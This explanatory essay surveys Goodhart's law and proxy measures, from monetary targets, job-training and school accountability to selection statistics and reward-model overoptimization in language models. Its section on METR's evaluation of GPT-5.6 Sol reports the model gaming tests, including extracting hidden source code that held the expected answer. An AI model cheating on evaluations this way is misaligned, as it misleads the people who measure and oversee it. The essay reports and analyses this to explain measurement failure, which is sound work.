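Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that assigned people at random and followed their employment for nine years. With data from only the first six quarters, the index closely predicted the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 35 percent smaller than with the full nine years of results. This can happen because later employment depends on many things unrelated to the training, such as illness or a local factory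 closing, and the index leaves out that noise.

The test was fairly easy because the index used early employment to predict average employment over a period that included those early quarters. It gives less reason to think that early employment would predict health or career satisfaction nine years later.

Online companies can test the method much more often because they run many experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 200 experiments that compared 1,098 versions of Netflix's service. They built an index from the first 14 days of each experiment and compared the conclusions drawn from it with the results on day 63. The two agreed about 95 percent of the time.

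If most of the versions made no detectable difference, that figure overstates how well the index works, since a method that always reported no effect would also agree with most of the results. A harder test is to identify the versions that had clearly done better by day 63. The index found 79 or 65 percent of them, depending on the analysis, so a company that relied on it would have missed many real improvements. Sixty-three days is also short compared with a career, and the outcomes covered how people used Netflix, not whether watching more of it was good for them.

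A college could judge a new advising programme without waiting for its students to reach 30 by building an index that predicts careers from first-year grades and completed credits. The college would need data on all three for students who started about twelve years ago, and it would have to assume that good grades lead to the same kinds of jobs now as they did then. If employers have since started to care less about grades, the index will overstate the programme's effect on students' careers, and the college may not find out for another decade.

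## What do people do when they are rewarded for a measure?

Most records that researchers use to check a proxy date from when people had little reason to alter it. Once pay, funding or reputation depends on the proxy, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do little for the goal. T.M. Landry allegedly falsified transcripts, but many responses are legal and much less dramatic. A separate problem is that a proxy can mislead even when nobody responds to it, simply because a decision-maker picks the highest scores.

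In the 1970s a management scholar, an economist and a psychologist each described what happens when people are rewarded for a measure. The three made different points, though writers now often treat their claims as one law.

### Kerr on rewarding the wrong behaviour

Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* describes organisations that reward one behaviour and hope for another. For example, an orphanage is supposed to place children in good homes, but its budget may depend on how many children live there. Each adoption then reduces the director's budget. Universities similarly hope for good teaching but promote people mainly for their research.

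Kerr put part of the blame on managers' fondness for simple, objective figures, but rewards can also go wrong without figures. He contrasted American soldiers in the Second World War, who could go home when the war was won, with those in Vietnam, who could go home when their tour of duty ended. A soldier in Vietnam therefore had more reason to stay out of danger than to help win.

Kerr's criticism applies even when a measure stays accurate after people are rewarded for it. The orphanage can count its children correctly, but nobody wanted it to be full.

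Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that such rewards may be sensible because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A university might reward research because its professors would otherwise neglect it, and rely on their consciences for teaching. This defence is reasonable if the professors still teach well, which the university would have to check.

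### Goodhart on monetary targets

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. They couldn't control inflation directly, so each bank looked for a measure of money that had closely followed national income, and so inflation, in the past, and tried to control that measure.

By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of this. But Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law*, an account reposted in 2018, that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

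At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a joke, based on a few observations and no deeper analysis.

One reason for the collapse is that banks can easily invent new kinds of financial asset (McIntyre, 2000). If a central bank limits the growth of ordinary deposits, commercial banks can offer savers a new account that falls outside the official definition of a deposit. The measured total then stays on target, although people have as much money to spend as before.

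The original relationship between money and inflation was real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. More data from the same period would only make the analyst more confident in a relationship that was about to change.

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument, now known as the Lucas critique. When a government changes its policy, people change their behaviour, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this argument but is somewhat more general, because it also covers how the authorities behave. Officials who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it.

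### How the law got its popular wording

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the growing number of official checks on British universities. Strathern cited the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

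Strathern's example was the upper second, a good but not outstanding British degree result. The more universities and students expect it, the less it shows about how one student compares with another. If 90 percent of students get at least an upper second, the result can only separate the bottom tenth from everyone else. This can happen without cheating, and even if students have learned more.

The new wording extends a remark about monetary statistics to every kind of measure and drops Goodhart's qualifier "tend to". Some versions go further, such as FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, which defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, even if nobody has set a target. Neither Goodhart's evidence nor Strathern's supports such a broad claim.

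### Campbell on corrupted indicators

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators, such as crime rates. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to corrupt the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in May 1974, about a year before Goodhart's remark.

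His example of police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that the police solve, shows how these two kinds of damage differ. Officers can make the rate inaccurate by not recording a complaint until they have solved the crime. Some also offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that the sociologist who studied the police believed the burglars hadn't committed. A burglar who confessed to more burglaries could then get a lighter sentence than one who confessed to fewer, so the use of clearance rates made sentencing less just as well as making the statistics less accurate.

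In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who were behind at school, and their pay depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. They defended this by pointing out that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be a valuable guide to learning under normal teaching, but not when the scores became the purpose of teaching.

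How an office evaluates its staff can also change whom they help. Employment officers judged by the number of cases they handled gave people quick, ineffective interviews. Officers judged by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on those who were easy to place and neglected those who needed help most.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He had good examples of how indicators become corrupt, but he couldn't say how often it happens or how large the reward has to be. Economists later worked out some of the conditions under which a reward does more harm than good.

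### When tasks compete for the same hours

Most employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure at least some of what their staff do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argue that this is because most jobs involve several tasks, and rewarding one draws time and attention away from the others. Their explanation is meant to cover even cases where the measures are good and workers respond strongly to incentives.

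Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She can spend the hours on skills that appear in a test or on skills that don't, such as planning a long piece of work. She finds both equally tiring and has no preference between them, so she divides her time as the school asks. Pupils need both kinds of skill, and as a simple way to express this, let the value of her work be

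value = tested hours × untested hours.

When the teacher spends 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on untested skills, the value is 400. The school then adds a bonus for test scores, so only the hours on tested skills earn her extra money. Since both kinds of work are equally tiring, she moves all her hours to the tested skills, and the value falls to zero.

Any bonus, however small, has this effect, even if the test measures the tested skills perfectly. The school does better with no bonus. A more accurate test of the same skills wouldn't help, but measuring the other skills might, because the school could then reward both.

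The example is extreme because most teachers care about their pupils and wouldn't drop half of their work for a few dollars. The result also depends on the neglected task being essential. If tested skills were worth nearly as much without the others, extra effort on them could make up for the loss. The teacher must also be willing to work without a bonus, since someone who isn't may still need one.

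### Baker's model

Many employers pay for results, so they need to know how large the reward should be. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by its distortion, which is how far it rewards the wrong mix of work, and its risk, which is how much luck affects it. A simple version of his model without luck shows the effect of distortion.

A worker puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into another. The goal and the rewarded measure are

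V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and Y = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂,

where the f's are what a unit of effort on each task adds to the goal, and the g's are what it adds to the measure. Effort costs the worker

½(a₁² + a₂²),

so each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the one before. The employer pays a fixed salary plus b for each unit of Y.

The worker chooses the effort that makes bY minus the cost of effort as large as possible. One more unit of effort on the first task brings in bg₁ and costs a₁, so the worker stops when the two are equal. The same applies to the second task, which gives

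a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂.

The f's don't appear here. The worker responds only to what raises the measure.

To judge the whole arrangement, we subtract the cost of effort from the value of the work. The bonus itself cancels out because it only moves money from the employer to the worker. Putting in the worker's choices gives

net result = b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²).

Suppose a tutor can teach mathematics or drill pupils in exam tricks. Only teaching serves the goal, so f = (1, 0). Each unit of teaching raises the exam score by 1 and each unit of drilling raises it by 2, so g = (1, 2). The net result is b − 2.5b².

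| Reward rate b | Teaching | Drilling | Exam score Y | Goal V | Cost of effort | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The exam score rises with every increase in the reward, but the net result is highest at a rate of 0.2. Above 0.4, the parties would be better off with no reward and no work. If the employer could measure teaching directly, g would be (1, 0), the best rate would be 1 and the net result would be 0.5. Rewarding the exam score at its best rate produces only a fifth of that.

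### Why weak rewards suit a badly aligned measure

The tutor does two units of drilling for each unit of teaching, whatever the reward. This matters little when the reward is low, because the first units of effort are easy. If the reward is high, the tutor works hard at both, and the drilling costs far more than the teaching is worth. Doubling the reward doubles the value of the work but quadruples the cost of effort.

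In general, the best rate is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²).

If we draw f and g as arrows from the same point, with an angle θ between them, the net result at this rate is

½(f₁² + f₂²) × cos²θ.

A perfect measure points in the same direction as the goal, so cos²θ is 1. For the tutor, the angle is about 63 degrees and cos²θ is 0.2, so the employer can get at most a fifth of the possible result. At 90 degrees, rewarding the measure encourages only effort that does nothing for the goal, so the best reward is zero.

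The rate of 0.2 depends partly on the score's units. If the examiners rescaled the score to make its arrow the same length as the goal's, the best rate would be about 0.45. That is still less than half the rate for a perfect measure, and the net result would still be 0.1.

Luck is another reason to keep rewards weak. A worker who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to make up for a bonus that depends partly on chance. In the usual version of the model, the denominator of the formula for b therefore includes an extra term, the worker's dislike of risk times the variance of the luck. If that term is 5 in the tutor's case, the best rate falls from 1/5 to 1/10.

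To find θ, an employer needs to know how the worker's effort changes the measure and the goal. The employer can't find it from the correlation between the two in past records, because both may depend on something else. For example, a damaged heart may cause both extra heartbeats and sudden death.

The tutor's drilling is an example of contamination. Deficiency has a different effect in this model. Suppose both tasks serve the goal equally but the measure covers only the first, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The best rate is then 1, the same as for a perfect measure, because effort on one task doesn't make the other harder. The employer gets half of the possible result and loses nothing by rewarding the measured task fully. When staff have to divide the same hours between the tasks, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker did, a strong reward also takes effort away from the unmeasured task. The effect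 of a large bonus on a deficient measure therefore depends a good deal on whether staff have time for both.

### Job training in the United States

A large American job-training programme made it possible to compare a rewarded measure with the goal itself. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, local centres trained people who were poor or out of work. The government wanted to raise trainees' long-term earnings, but it gave centres extra money for meeting standards based on short-term results, such as the share of trainees who had a job when they left and their starting wages.

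In the late 1980s, researchers also ran an experiment at 16 of the centres. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to either the programme or a control group that couldn't join it for 18 months. The difference between the groups' later earnings showed how much the training had helped.

James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith compared the rewarded measures with these experimental results in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002). The short-run measures of pay and employment were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-run effects. A centre could therefore earn awards without helping its trainees more than other centres did.

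The measures recorded trainees' early results, not how much the training improved them, so a centre could raise its figures by accepting people who would soon have found work anyway, as the employment officers in Campbell's example did. But Heckman and colleagues estimated that this selection made little difference to the programme's overall benefit, because the people favoured gained about as much from the training as others did.

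Some staff also resisted the incentive. At a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found that caseworkers preferred to help the applicants with the worst job prospects, although this was likely to lower the centre's results. Staff who care about the goal can limit the damage from a poor measure, but an employer can't assume they will.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied when training centres reported their results. A trainee's result depended on whether they had a job on the day they officially left the programme. The centre could choose that day, within about 90 days of the end of training.

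Suppose ten people finish a course and five have jobs. If the centre reports them all at once, its employment rate is 50 percent. If it first reports only the five with jobs, it can wait up to 90 days to report the others, and report any who find work on their first day in the job. If two do, its rate is 70 percent, although the training was the same. The rate stays at 70 percent even if some of the seven lose their jobs soon afterwards.

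Courty and Marschke found that centres timed their reports to win awards, and that the end of the accounting year affected this timing. A centre that had already met its standard, or had no hope of meeting it, could report its unemployed trainees before the year ended so that it had fewer failures left to report the next year. Courty and Marschke also found signs that this gaming made the training less effective.

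### Jobs for law graduates

American law schools have strong reasons to care about their employment figures, because the influential *U.S. News & World Report* rankings depend partly on how many graduates have jobs some months after finishing. When the market for lawyers collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, many schools funded jobs for their own graduates, often in public agencies or charities.

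Suppose 160 of a school's 200 graduates, or 80 percent, find work. If the school funds temporary posts for another 20 at $20,000 each, its employment rate rises to 90 percent at a cost of $400,000. If that raises its ranking, the school might attract more applicants than if it had spent the money on teaching.

The practice made the figures harder to interpret, because a job offer from a law firm is some evidence that the firm values the graduate's skills, while a school-funded job shows only that the school was willing to pay. Some school-funded jobs still gave graduates their first legal experience and led to permanent work, and an unemployed lawyer may need the help whatever the school's motive.

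*U.S. News* began to give school-funded jobs less weight in its rankings. In 2015 the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, decided that such a job could count as long-term only if it lasted at least a year and paid at least $40,000. This made it more expensive for a school to improve its employment figures by funding jobs itself.

The lower weight also penalised jobs that schools had good reasons to fund. When Yale Law School withdrew from the *U.S. News* rankings in 2022, its dean complained that the rankings discouraged fellowships for graduates who wanted to work in the public interest. *U.S. News* then agreed to give full weight to long-term, full-time fellowships. A count of school-funded jobs can't show whether a school funded them to help graduates into public service, to raise its ranking, or both.

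### A school paid from its graduates' salaries

If a measure stops too early, a school could instead tie its income to what its graduates earn. BloomTech, an online coding school founded in 2017 as Lambda School, seemed to do this. Instead of paying fees in advance, students could typically agree to pay 17 percent of their income for two years once they earned at least $50,000, up to a total of $30,000. The school told students that it made money only when they did.

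A graduate who earned $60,000 would pay $10,200 a year, or $20,400 in all. One who earned $49,000 would pay nothing. This gave the school more reason to care whether its graduates found jobs than if it had collected its fees on the first day. But it would get the same $20,400 from the graduate earning $60,000 whether that person would have earned $58,000 or $30,000 without the course, so it could make money by choosing students who were already employable.

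BloomTech also had less incentive to help students find jobs than they thought, because it sold many of the agreements to investors. Once it had sold an agreement, it had its money whether or not the student later found a job. It then had a stronger reason to enrol more students, which high placement rates would help it do.

In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred. According to the Bureau, BloomTech had advertised that between 71 and 86 percent of its students got jobs, while its private figures were closer to 50 percent. Allred had also publicised a 100 percent placement rate for a group that had only one student. The Bureau found that the company had misled students by claiming the agreements weren't loans. It banned BloomTech from consumer lending, banned Allred from student lending for ten years, and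 imposed penalties of more than $164,000.

The BloomTech case shows that a school can have reasons to exaggerate its results even when its reward is based on salaries. The case is about false claims and lending, so it doesn't show that the school taught badly, or that every school paid this way will behave as BloomTech did. When judging such a contract, it helps to know who will own it by the time the student starts work.

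### Pressure on Texas high schools

Rewards and penalties tied to a measure can also serve the goal. In the 1990s Texas rated its high schools Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, partly by the share of pupils who passed the state's tenth-grade exams. The pass rate needed for an Acceptable rating rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 50 percent in 2000, so a school that was safely Acceptable one year might be at risk of a Low-Performing rating the next.

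David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues used these changes in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). They predicted each school's pass rate from its pupils' eighth-grade scores, and estimated how likely the rate was to fall just above or below a threshold. They then compared year groups at the same school that faced different amounts of pressure, and followed the pupils into college and work.

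When a school risked a Low-Performing rating, its pupils did better in the exams, were more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree, and earned about 1 percent more at age 25. The schools had to raise test scores, and whatever they did to raise them also helped pupils years later. For example, pupils at these schools took more mathematics, which can raise their scores while teaching them the subject.

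Pressure to reach the higher Recognized rating had no overall benefit and seriously harmed pupils with low scores, who were less likely to get a degree and earned less at 25. One reason seems to be that schools placed more of them in special education, where their scores didn't count towards the rating. This could raise a school's pass rate without helping those pupils to pass.

This was more tempting near the higher threshold, and some arithmetic may explain why. Suppose two schools each have 100 pupils and each is five percentage points short of the rate it needs.

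| School | Pupils who pass | Pass rate needed | Extra passes needed | Or failing pupils to exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | 35 | 40% | 5 | 13 |
| High-scoring | 65 | 70% | 5 | 8 |

Each school needs five more pupils to pass. The high-scoring school could instead exempt 8 pupils, but the low-scoring school would have to exempt 13, which is harder to justify and more likely to attract attention. This explanation is incomplete because schools at risk of the lowest rating may also have had more room to improve their teaching.

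Both kinds of school used the same exam, so nobody could have predicted these results from the exam alone. In Baker's terms, f and g depend on what people can do to raise the measure, and that differed between schools. The exemption for special education let schools easily raise the pass rate without teaching anyone more, and this hurt the pupils who most needed help.

Pay at 25 may understate the benefit of going to college, so the gain for pupils at schools that risked the lowest rating may be larger later in life. The losses among low-scoring pupils at the other schools are harder to dismiss, because those pupils earned less and were also less likely to get a degree.

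## How hard can a proxy be maximised before it stops helping?

Anyone who picks the people with the highest scores will pick some who are very good and some whose scores are too high. This happens even if nobody tries to raise their score. If the errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, stricter selection keeps improving the result, though by less than the scores rise. If a few errors are enormous, very strict selection can bring no benefit. Maximising a proxy can also do harm by taking resources away from something the proxy omits.

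### What selection does by itself

Suppose a college interviews its applicants, and the interview scores have a correlation of .5 with how well the applicants would do there. If both follow normal distributions, and we measure each in standard deviations from the average applicant, then

average goal of those chosen = 0.5 × average score of those chosen.

| Share chosen | Average score | Average goal | Correlation among those chosen |
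|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | .33 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | .26 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 | .21 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | .18 |

Choosing the top 1 percent of applicants instead of the top 20 percent nearly doubles their average on the goal, so being selective is still worthwhile, but the gap between score and goal also grows, from 0.70 to 1.33. An applicant can score highly by being good or by having a lucky interview, and the highest scorers have usually benefited from both. A college that expects its students to be as good as their scores will therefore be disappointed every year, even though it chose as well as it could with the scores it had.

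This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means moving each score towards the average according to how unreliable it is:

expected goal = score × (variance of goal) / (variance of goal + variance of error).

Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error in a single interview has a variance of 3, so that the interview score and the goal have a correlation of .5. An applicant who scores 4 points above average in one interview has an expected goal of 4 × 1/4 = 1. Another applicant averages 2 points above average over four interviews. Averaging cuts the error variance to 0.75, so this applicant's expected goal is 2 / 1.75, or about 1.14, and the second applicant should rank higher. If everyone has the same number of interviews, correcting for error lowers the college's expectations without changing whom it admits.

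The last column of the table shows that the scores become less and less useful for distinguishing among those chosen, as happened with the wartime pilots who had passed training. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this pattern benign because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation falls towards zero. They prove that it also occurs with normally distributed errors that are related to the goal, provided the goal varies more than the errors do.

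### When a few errors are enormous

Suppose 10,000 people apply for scholarships. Their scores match the goal exactly, except that a clerk has accidentally added 10 standard deviations to the scores of ten random applicants.

| Number chosen | Average goal with correct scores | Average goal with ten wrong scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 0 |

The mistakes hardly matter when there are 2,000 scholarships. When there are only ten, they all go to applicants with wrong scores, and the winners are no better on average than applicants chosen at random. This happens even though the scores have a correlation of about .95 with the goal across all applicants. Choosing the ten winners by interview score, which has a correlation of only .5 with the goal, would have given them an average goal value of about 1.7.

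The clerk's mistakes would be easy to spot because they are all the same size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution, as with incomes. Heavy-tailed errors come in every size, so there may be no obvious gap between the wrong scores and the right ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting everything that scores above a cutoff on a proxy whose errors are independent of the goal. If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme values of the goal are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average goal value of what is accepted back to its level without selection. If the errors have very light tails, as normal errors do, and the goal has no upper limit, that average rises without limit as the cutoff rises.

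The goal can also rise before it falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. With one such power law, errors above 20 average 30, and errors above 19 average 28.5. Suppose a candidate's score is the goal plus an error, the goal runs from 0 to 1, and the cutoff is a score of 20. Candidates with a goal of 0 need an error of at least 20, so those admitted have an average score of 30. Candidates with a goal of 1 need an error of at least 19, and those admitted have an average score of 29.5, which is lower than the average for the worse candidates.

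El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the fraction of candidates accepted should be no smaller than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. That is about half of all candidates at a correlation of .9, and about 14 percent even at .99. This limit would rule out most competitive admissions, but it depends on power-law errors and a goal with a fixed maximum. It doesn't apply to normally distributed errors, for which the top 1 percent were still much better than the top 20 percent at a correlation of .5.

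They also found that a proxy becomes more reliable at its highest values if the goal has a heavier tail than the errors. This could happen in a field where a few people achieve vastly more than everyone else and the proxy is never wrong by much.

Most of these results assume that the size of someone's error is unrelated to how good they are. In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out a case in which the largest errors tend to go to the people who score lowest on the goal, as they might if the weakest applicants exaggerate the most. Raising the cutoff then pushes the goal towards its minimum among the people chosen, so they are worse than a random group. In their example, the goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so lighter tails aren't always safer.

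### When the proxy leaves something out

A decision-maker who can move time and money around can raise a proxy without choosing better people or products, and whatever the proxy omits may get worse as a result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that does this for its designer. In its example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tells the machine to maximise only the first two. All four compete for users' limited attention, so the model requires their squares to add up to no more than 100.

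Here is one path the machine could take from an invented starting point.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine trades 2 points of diversity for 4 points of revenue, which is a good exchange. Later it trades 4 points of diversity for only 2 of revenue, and it continues because the proxy is still rising. Someone who checked only the first half would conclude that the proxy worked very well.

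Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a much worse outcome is certain under two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually make this true, because gaining each extra unit of revenue eventually means giving up something worth more. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, maximising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever method the machine uses.

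The second condition matters in practice because, if diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the website ends up worse than it started, but not disastrously so. A school that cuts music lessons to improve its test scores can only cut them to zero, but the damage to pupils' health from constant pressure could go much further. The theorem describes only where the process ends, so it doesn't rule out large gains along the way. If the machine could keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and weighted the others as the designer does, any gain in the proxy would be a gain in utility.

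### Manheim and Garrabrant's classification

These failures have different causes, though people often call them all Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores include lucky errors | Selection | Interview scores |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Selection | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
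| Causal | An action changes the link between proxy and goal | Intervention | Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Other people or agents | Training centres that timed their reports to win awards |

The regressional form of Goodhart's law is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. It includes cases with heavy-tailed errors, because the decision-maker is still selecting for error. But Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model has normal errors, so it doesn't show that the whole gain from selecting on the proxy can disappear.

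The extremal kind often comes from fitting a simple rule to ordinary cases. If every applicant in the records studied between 5 and 30 hours a week, a straight line may describe the benefit of study quite well in that range. But it will also predict very high results for someone who studies 100 hours a week, and a college that looks for the highest prediction will select that applicant.

Omitted attributes are harder to classify. The machine in the example intervenes in the world, which suggests the causal kind, but the harm appears only at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the four kinds often occur together, so asking which of them could affect a particular decision is more useful than giving each case a single label.

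### Measuring the turning point

These models show when a proxy could stop helping, but not when a real one does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) seems to be the first paper to measure this systematically. It studies language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will like. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want.

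The researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people, because collecting enough human opinions to measure the goal at every stage would have been very expensive. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models as proxies on most of the results. They then maximised a proxy's score and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

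They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, called KL divergence, and took its square root, d. For best-of-n,

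d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The formulas that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. By calculus, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Here is the best-of-n curve with invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, on a scale where the original model's average answer scores zero.

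| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With these values, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and choosing from more than about 150 makes the result worse. The researchers chose the real best-of-n formula after looking at up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

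Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. A larger language model gave better answers from the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

One question in the study is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's, but its gold score was below that of the original model's average answer. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly above the sponge's. Most people would surely prefer the sponge. The gold model is itself a proxy, so the study measures the gap between two models' scores and leaves out the further gap between the gold model and people.

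Regressional error can't explain the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal error, the gold score would always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mostly extremal. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

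Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two openly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they probably are not.

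### GPT-5.6 Sol's test results

Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 family, which they thought were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. By 2026, testers had trouble measuring one model because it exploited the test so often.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Instead of solving some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

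| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates come from the same test runs, so the scoring rule alone makes the highest more than 20 times the lowest. The rule can also change how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, at 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

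METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success rewards the model for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high if METR missed other cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

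This evaluation shows that a model can now raise its score by exploiting the test, a possibility the 2022 curves left out. It is only one evaluation, so it doesn't give a new curve to replace the one from 2022.

### Admissions and hiring

The selection arithmetic applies to choosing students and staff, as long as scores and outcomes are roughly normal. An employer who hires the top 5 percent of applicants on a test that correlates .5 with job performance should expect their scores to average about two standard deviations above the applicant mean, but their performance to average only about one standard deviation above it.

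Heavy-tailed errors are less of a worry for an exam with a maximum mark, which limits how far a score can overstate ability. They are more likely with measures that have no ceiling, such as salary or a scientist's citation count. A forged transcript can have a similar effect, and a college with very few places is most likely to fill them with applicants who forged their transcripts.

The theorem about omitted attributes is relevant to schools and families who move time from other activities into preparing for admission, though the loss may be modest if the omitted activities can't fall below zero. The theorem doesn't apply to choosing among existing applicants, because ranking them by grades doesn't reduce their other qualities.

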